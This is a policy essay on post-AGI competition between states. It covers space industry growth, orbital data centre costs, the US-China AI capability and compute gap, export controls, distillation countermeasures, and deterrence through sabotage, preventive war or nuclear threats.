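In Armstrong and Sandberg's model of a Dyson swarm, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and the collecting area doubles every seven or eight months on average. The essayist who described three stages of competition rebuilt the model using asteroids instead of Mercury, added time for refining metal, and got somewhere between 20 and 60 years. But the essayist also suspects that after AGI, making a collector would take days or weeks, not the five years Armstrong and Sandberg allow. Kokotajlo pointed out that with monthly doublings, a million tonnes of machines could grow to the mass of Mercury in about four years.

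Nobody has done the detailed engineering needed to settle this. Epoch AI wants researchers to choose a specific technology, state what they assume about AI, and estimate how long the technology would take to build. It could name only one public example, Binder's work on solar power for Earth. Estimates of doubling times in space are therefore even less certain than those for Earth.

The order of events depends less on doubling times than this dispute suggests. In the Mercury model, the first square kilometre of panels produces about 3 gigawatts. Industry on Earth starts with 20 terawatts, nearly 7,000 times as much, which puts it almost 13 doublings ahead. If both double at the same pace, the swarm will still be almost 13 doublings behind when industry on Earth has grown a hundredfold. The swarm would then need about 13 years to reach that level with annual doublings, or about 13 months with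 monthly ones.

Space industry could narrow the gap by starting larger or growing faster. A first shipment a thousand times as big would eliminate ten of the 13 doublings. If the swarm doubled every 7.6 months and industry on Earth doubled once a year, Earth would use up its room for hundredfold growth in less than seven years, and the swarm would match it after about 12. The swarm would probably take longer, because in the Mercury model it adds no new collectors for the first five years.

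### What could pull industry into orbit early

Companies might move into space before Earth fills up if operating there became cheaper than operating on Earth. AI data centres are the most likely to go first, because they need a great deal of power and can send their output to Earth by radio or laser, whereas a steelworks in orbit would have to ship its steel back.

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates how far launch prices must fall for solar power in orbit to compete with power on Earth. A solar panel in an orbit with nearly constant sunlight produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Launch now costs about $1,500 a kilogram. At $250 a kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost the same as an off-grid solar supply on Earth that ran day and night. At $50, it would be cheaper than any present source of power on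 Earth.

A data centre also needs chips, cooling and a structure to hold them, so the whole facility breaks even only at about $100 a kilogram.

| Location | Cost per gigawatt over five years |
|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Earth, own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 a kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 a kilogram and lighter hardware | $35.0 billion |
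| Orbit, launch at $50 a kilogram and much lighter hardware | $30.3 billion |

Every cost figure includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware, which limits how much anyone can save by moving to orbit. Even the most favourable orbital case is only 18% cheaper than the best option on the ground.

Whether launch becomes that cheap depends on Starship. In May 2026, Forethought estimated that launch would cost about $475 a kilogram if each rocket flew only once, $93 if both stages flew ten times, and $51 if they flew 25 times. SpaceX first caught an upper stage that November but has yet to fly one again. A reader of Forethought's podcast page on the subject put the chance of $100 a kilogram by 2032 at less than 5%.

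Engineers also disagree about cooling. With no air to carry heat away, a data centre in orbit has to radiate it. BCG's *Space-based data centers cost outlook* lists cooling and repairs as the main bottlenecks. Forethought thinks light carbon-fibre radiators running at 20–40°C could shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station and account for 2–5% of the total cost. But nobody has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. Forethought is more worried about repairs. If 9% of the chips fail each year and no one can replace them, a data centre will lose 38% of its computing power in five years.

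In Forethought's slow scenario, companies put about 4 gigawatts of computing into orbit in 2031, when data centres on the ground may use over 100 gigawatts. In the fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts is in orbit by the end of 2030. Forethought thinks a significant share of computing power is unlikely to be in orbit before 2030, though most new computing power could go there during the 2030s.

These scenarios assume transformative AI does not arrive. If it did, robots might make rockets cheaper, but they would also make solar farms on Earth cheaper, so launch prices might have to fall further before orbit could compete. Public opposition could matter more than price. Local resistance had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of American data centre projects by mid-2025, and voters who object to data centres would probably object to panels on a third of the land. Industry might then leave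 Earth while there was still plenty of physical room.

Even in the fast scenario, orbital data centres would use only about half a percent as much energy as humans use today. Their chips and panels would all come from Earth and would need replacing about every five years, so the data centres could not grow without Earth. They would also be easy to destroy. Their main effect on the balance of power would be to give whoever controls launch more customers and more practice.

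### Which advantage comes first

Let E be the date when someone gains a decisive advantage on Earth, and S the date when someone gains a lasting advantage from space. Either might never come. The negotiation window closes at E or S, whichever comes first, unless something else, such as a blockade of launches, closes it earlier.

A treaty or technical setback that delays S by five years does not extend the window if E comes first. If S would have come first, the delay extends the window by five years or by the gap between S and E, whichever is shorter. For example, if S would have come in 2045 and E in 2048, the delay adds three years, because the window then closes at E.

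Suppose E comes first in 70% of cases. A five-year delay in S can then help in only the other 30%, so the average gain is at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 years. Delaying E by five years would add at most 3.5 years on average, and delaying both would add the full five. The 70% is the essayist's personal estimate of how likely the long-term future is to be settled on Earth, which is not quite the same as the chance that E comes first. Different odds would change the first two figures in proportion.

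The growth estimates give some idea of when each order is likely. Let S be the moment when a swarm produces more power than an Earth that has grown a hundredfold. If the first square kilometre of panels reaches Mercury five years after AGI and the swarm then doubles every 7.6 months, S would come about 17 years after AGI. On the earlier assumptions, a country with 70% of world output would reach 99 to 1 after about ten years. If nuclear weapons did not protect its rivals, E would come about seven years before S.

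An alliance with 50.5% would run out of room to grow on Earth before it reached 99 to 1, so S might well come first. The same could happen to a larger leader if rivals copied its technology as it grew. A five-year delay in S would be worth much more in those cases than on average.

The illustration assumes that delaying S leaves E unchanged, but a ban on using space resources could move E in either direction. It might bring E forward, because money that would have gone into asteroid mines would go into factories and weapons on Earth. It might instead prevent E, if a leader with a narrow majority reached the planet's limits and had to stop growing while others caught up.

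### When an agreement should take effect

William MacAskill favours delaying the large-scale use of space resources to keep options open. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests that states could ban certain uses, require many countries to approve each claim, or develop norms against taking too much. With a promise not to seize unclaimed resources in the near term, an industrial explosion would stop at a level about nine orders of magnitude lower.

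Such rules need not apply immediately. MacAskill proposes "if... then" agreements that would take effect only under certain conditions, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

The 1% trigger depends on S, because only activity in space can set it off. If E comes first, the trigger could fire after one country had already won. An industrial explosion on Earth would make this worse by raising the threshold. One percent of world output is about $1.2 trillion today. After a hundredfold expansion, it would equal the whole world's current output, and a country could outproduce everyone else 99 to 1 before the space economy grew that large.

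Without an industrial explosion, the same trigger might fire too early. The space economy is already about half a percent of world output, and most of it has nothing to do with mining. A hundred gigawatts of orbital data centres, at $35 billion per gigawatt every five years, would add about $700 billion a year and take the space economy's share past 1%. States could avoid both problems by choosing an absolute measure, such as the tonnes of material mined beyond Earth, but this trigger would also fire late if E came first.

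An agreement that took effect at the start of an intelligence explosion would not depend on S. It would probably apply years before either date, while both sides could still refuse a bad deal. But it would be hard to agree on when the explosion had started. Telescopes can see factories in space, but faster AI research happens inside companies that have reasons to hide it. Binder observes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Some governments might think that was enough to trigger the agreement, and others might disagree. Governments would need to choose measurable signs in advance, such as how much AI speeds up research, and give inspectors enough access to check them.

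States could also delay E directly by slowing the race on Earth. MacAskill suggests international limits on the number of chips or power stations built each year, and points out that physical construction is slower and easier to see than a change in software. One country could limit itself first and invite its rival to do the same. MacAskill thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would prefer a slower explosion, because people who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order. But in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes such restraint unstable.

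Any agreement would also need a suitable term. MacAskill wants early rules on space to expire unless states renew them, because nobody yet knows how people should use its resources. The precedent is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. If output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold in five years and more than 500-fold in nine. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. A space treaty with that kind of limit would come up for renewal sooner if AI progress sped up, while the weaker side might still have something to bargain with.

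## Whether rivals could catch up or intervene first

A hundredfold expansion on Earth would not make any country dominant if every large country expanded as much. In Davidson's growth model, the leader pulls ahead only as long as other countries neither copy its technology nor stop it by force. If they do either, a decisive advantage on Earth may never arrive, and the slow pace of building in space would leave time to negotiate.

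### Why technology tends to spread

A country behind the technological frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson points out that the same has happened in AI, where the Chinese company DeepSeek copied and improved on American companies' training methods for its R1 model. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph of how results improved with extra computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also use spies and hackers to take what companies don't publish, and they can buy robots and take them apart to learn how they work.

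AI companies also have strong reasons to sell abroad. Abundant machine thinking is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. In Davidson's example, American AI systems teach German workers to build robots with the machines they already have, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

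A single American AI company could charge German factory owners monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the factory owners might keep most of them. Davidson wonders whether American companies could use their profits to buy up most of the world's factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything. But the German government could still tax or seize any factory they bought in Germany.

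If copying keeps everyone's growth rate the same, a leader with 60% of world output stays at 60%, however large the world economy becomes.

### When copying might fail

To prevent copying, a government would have to forbid sales that make its own citizens richer. American companies would resist this, and many Americans would dislike shutting out fellow democracies. A ban might also send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

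Davidson thinks the most likely way to overcome these obstacles is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on AI chips and denies AGI to authoritarian countries. Such a bloc could still trade with German factories, so it would give up much less than a country acting alone. If China led in AI, it could form its own bloc. The other possibility is a coup in the leading country, whose new rulers could block any sale they chose to.

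The American government has already shown that it can hold back its own companies. In 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But when it considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, American technology companies objected, and by September it had taken no steps against those models.

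### How far behind rivals are

Chinese AI developers have stayed months rather than years behind American ones. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, every top model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind.

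Some people concluded that China had closed its AI gap with the United States when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

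Tests of hacking ability a week later gave a different result. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave each model 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so with an average of 20 of the flaws (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

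The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. Several reports give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage of performance. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% (Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026)), and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). These percentages are hard to use here because nobody knows how much a 3% lower score would matter in designing weapons or running factories.

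Any country with enough computers can run open-weight models, so it need not be further behind the frontier than they are. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In hacking, the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. But these comparisons cover only released models, so they would understate the lead of a company that kept its best system for its own research.

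### Computing power and the November chip rule

Countries are much further apart in computing power than in the quality of their models. The United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. These are Epoch AI's estimates, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

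Chinese estimates are higher. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimated that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, and he expected China's share to reach 30% by 2030 (Li, 2026, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures seem to include ordinary computing as well as AI.

On Epoch AI's figures, the United States could run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model as China. Once AI systems do most research, the United States could therefore improve its models much faster than China, even if the two countries' models are close in quality.

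Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage by renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries. That threshold is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia,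 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The policy has also loosened in some respects. In January 2026 BIS set out conditions under which it might license some advanced chips for sale to China itself. The November rule also abolished a control on exporting the weights of AI models, which an earlier administration had issued but officials never enforced. Shortages also encourage substitutes, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*).

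### Measures against distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, is a cheap way to catch up. Any company that sells access to its model makes distillation possible, though OpenAI and Anthropic have been getting better at detecting and blocking it.

Late in November these measures seemed to be having an effect. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month, with about three trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It did not, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the new chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, from six months to a year or more, if it lost all access to computing power abroad. This comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*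 (2026), which relies on anonymous sources.

Less frequent releases would widen the gap even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year, so the average lag would grow by three months.

Chinese developers may find ways round the shortage. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. It is too early to know whether the November measures will slow China much, and a few delayed releases would be weak evidence that they had.

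### What a lag of months is worth

Suppose two economies of equal size follow the same path, but one starts L months later. If output doubles every T months, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as large as the follower. The table gives this ratio for a lag of four months, for the eight months that CAISI found, and for the longest lag in Epoch AI's data.

| Doubling time of output | 4 months behind | 8 months behind | 14 months behind |
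|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years (3% growth a year) | 1.01 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 1 year | 1.3 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 months | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 128 to 1 |
| 1 month | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 | about 16,000 to 1 |

A lag of a few months makes almost no difference at today's growth rates, and not much if output doubles annually, which is roughly the pace Binder expects with existing production methods. For an eight-month lead to produce a 10 to 1 advantage, output would have to double every 2.4 months. That is faster than any rate Binder thinks possible without new technology, but slower than the doubling times of weeks that Davidson considers plausible eventually.

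The table assumes that a lag in AI produces an equal lag in industry, though the industrial lag could be shorter or longer. China already makes over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, so it might take less time to build robots using a slightly worse model than the United States took using a better one. But a country without enough chips might be unable to run even a good model in most of its factories.

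The lag matters sooner in weapons research. If AI made military research 30 times faster, an eight-month lead would be equivalent to the 20-year lead that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive.

But the lag may not stay at eight months. If AI speeds up copying as much as discovery, a follower that now needs eight months to reproduce an advance might need only a few weeks. The danger is greatest if research accelerates while copying still depends on slow work such as smuggling chips, recruiting engineers or building a factory.

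### Sabotage as a deterrent

Davidson's essay sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force, but a country that could not catch up might still try to stop the leader.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. It calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried this, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. The paper holds that MAIM already roughly describes relations between the great powers. It recommends that states make the standoff more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections.

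A credible threat of sabotage would preserve a weaker country's bargaining position, because the leader would need that country's consent to finish the most important project on Earth. The threat is more useful when the weaker country is only a short way behind. Sabotage that delayed the leader by eight months would erase an eight-month lead but would hardly matter if the lead were five years.

Critics doubt that states could rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe one another's progress well enough, so a state might miss a breakthrough or attack because of one that had not happened. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens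 punishment after a visible attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival is about to achieve. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that nuclear deterrence also worked without exact red lines.

The two governments have not agreed on what would justify an attack. The Center for American Progress reported that, before talks on AI planned for September 2026, Chinese state television asked for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". An AI project that could lead to a decisive advantage would be both a security threat and technological competition. The think tank wants the two countries to define such threats together and set up an emergency line for warnings about AI.

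Sabotaging the leader also gets harder as its lead grows. If the hacking tests of Kimi K3 are a guide, the country with the best AI will be better at breaking into its rivals' computers, and probably at defending its own. It could also keep copies of its model weights in many places. The leader could then sabotage its rivals more easily than they could sabotage it, so sabotage would help close the negotiation window instead of keeping it open as intended.

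After AGI, the weaker side would also need to slow the stronger side's industrial growth. Hackers might stop one training run but could not easily stop thousands of self-replicating factories. By that stage, effective sabotage would be hard to distinguish from war.

### Preventive war

Fearon and Powell explain why a declining power may attack before its rival becomes too strong, but states have often considered such attacks and held back. In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet Union about action against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested, the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb the following year.

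States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes when the target was weak and easy to find. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, but Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret on a larger scale. An attack on a leading AI power would be much harder, because it would have to destroy data centres and chip factories in several countries, and the leader could replace them quickly if its industry was doubling every few months. The attacker would also have to expect nuclear retaliation.

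The possibility of preventive war can still help the weaker side before anyone fights. Like the rising state in Powell's model, a leader that feared an attack would have reason to prevent it by offering a share of space or limits on its own growth. But the threat is credible only while the weaker side could do serious damage, so that side has to obtain concessions early.

An actual war would most likely destroy both sides' bargaining positions. Whichever side lost could no longer refuse a bad deal, and if the attack failed, the leader would be much less willing to offer a good one. A long war might ruin both and leave the asteroids to a country that had stayed out. The leader might also start the war itself, to stop its rivals from copying what it had discovered.

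### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons preserve a bargaining position for longer than a strong economy does, because they deter even a far richer rival until it can neutralize them.

Nuclear threats are less useful for getting a share of space than for deterring an attack. A leader can outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, by adding factories and mines every month, and no single factory or mine is worth a nuclear war. China could credibly threaten to retaliate if the United States invaded, and perhaps if it shot down Chinese rockets, but the threat would hardly be credible if American machines had merely reached another asteroid first.

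A nuclear-armed country could therefore insist on being free to launch, but it would struggle to demand more of space than its own industry could reach. It would keep even that share only if its nuclear deterrent lasted until its space mining operations had their own defenses.

Using the weapons would end the bargaining, and both countries might lose the cities, launch sites and factories that made a share of space worth having. A country also cannot use the threat often, because each time it backs down, its rival learns more about what it will tolerate.

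### What to measure

The most useful number is followers' lag behind the leader divided by the time output takes to double. If the lag is less than one doubling, technology is spreading faster than output doubles, and the leader is less than twice as large as an otherwise equal rival. At 3.3 doublings the leader is 10 times as large, and at 6.6 it is 99 times as large. Today's lag of four to eight months is between 1% and 3% of a doubling. Researchers should measure the lag on private tests, and in robotics and manufacturing as well as in AI models.

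The trend in the lag matters as much as its size. If research becomes ten times faster, an eight-month lag would have to fall to about three weeks for copying to keep pace, and a follower still eight months behind would be ten times further behind in progress. The first evidence about the chip rule should come after 17 February 2027, when data centres must have their licences. If Moonshot keeps releasing major models every six months, and they stay as close to the frontier as before, the controls are probably not slowing diffusion much.

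Governments could also track where robots are and who can switch them off. If the robots in a German factory depend on an AI model in a data centre in Virginia, the American government could stop them within minutes, and Germany would be in a weak position to bargain. If the factory ran an open-weight model on its own computers, with spare parts from European suppliers, it would keep working. A better measure of how far automation has spread than the total number of machines would be the share of automated production outside the leading country that could run for a year without the leader's chips, models or parts.

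Outsiders cannot easily measure how far a company's best internal model is ahead of the best one it sells. If that lead grew from weeks to a year, rivals might seem to be keeping up with the company's released models while falling behind in everything it did with the unreleased one. Inspectors would need access to companies' internal test results to measure the lead.
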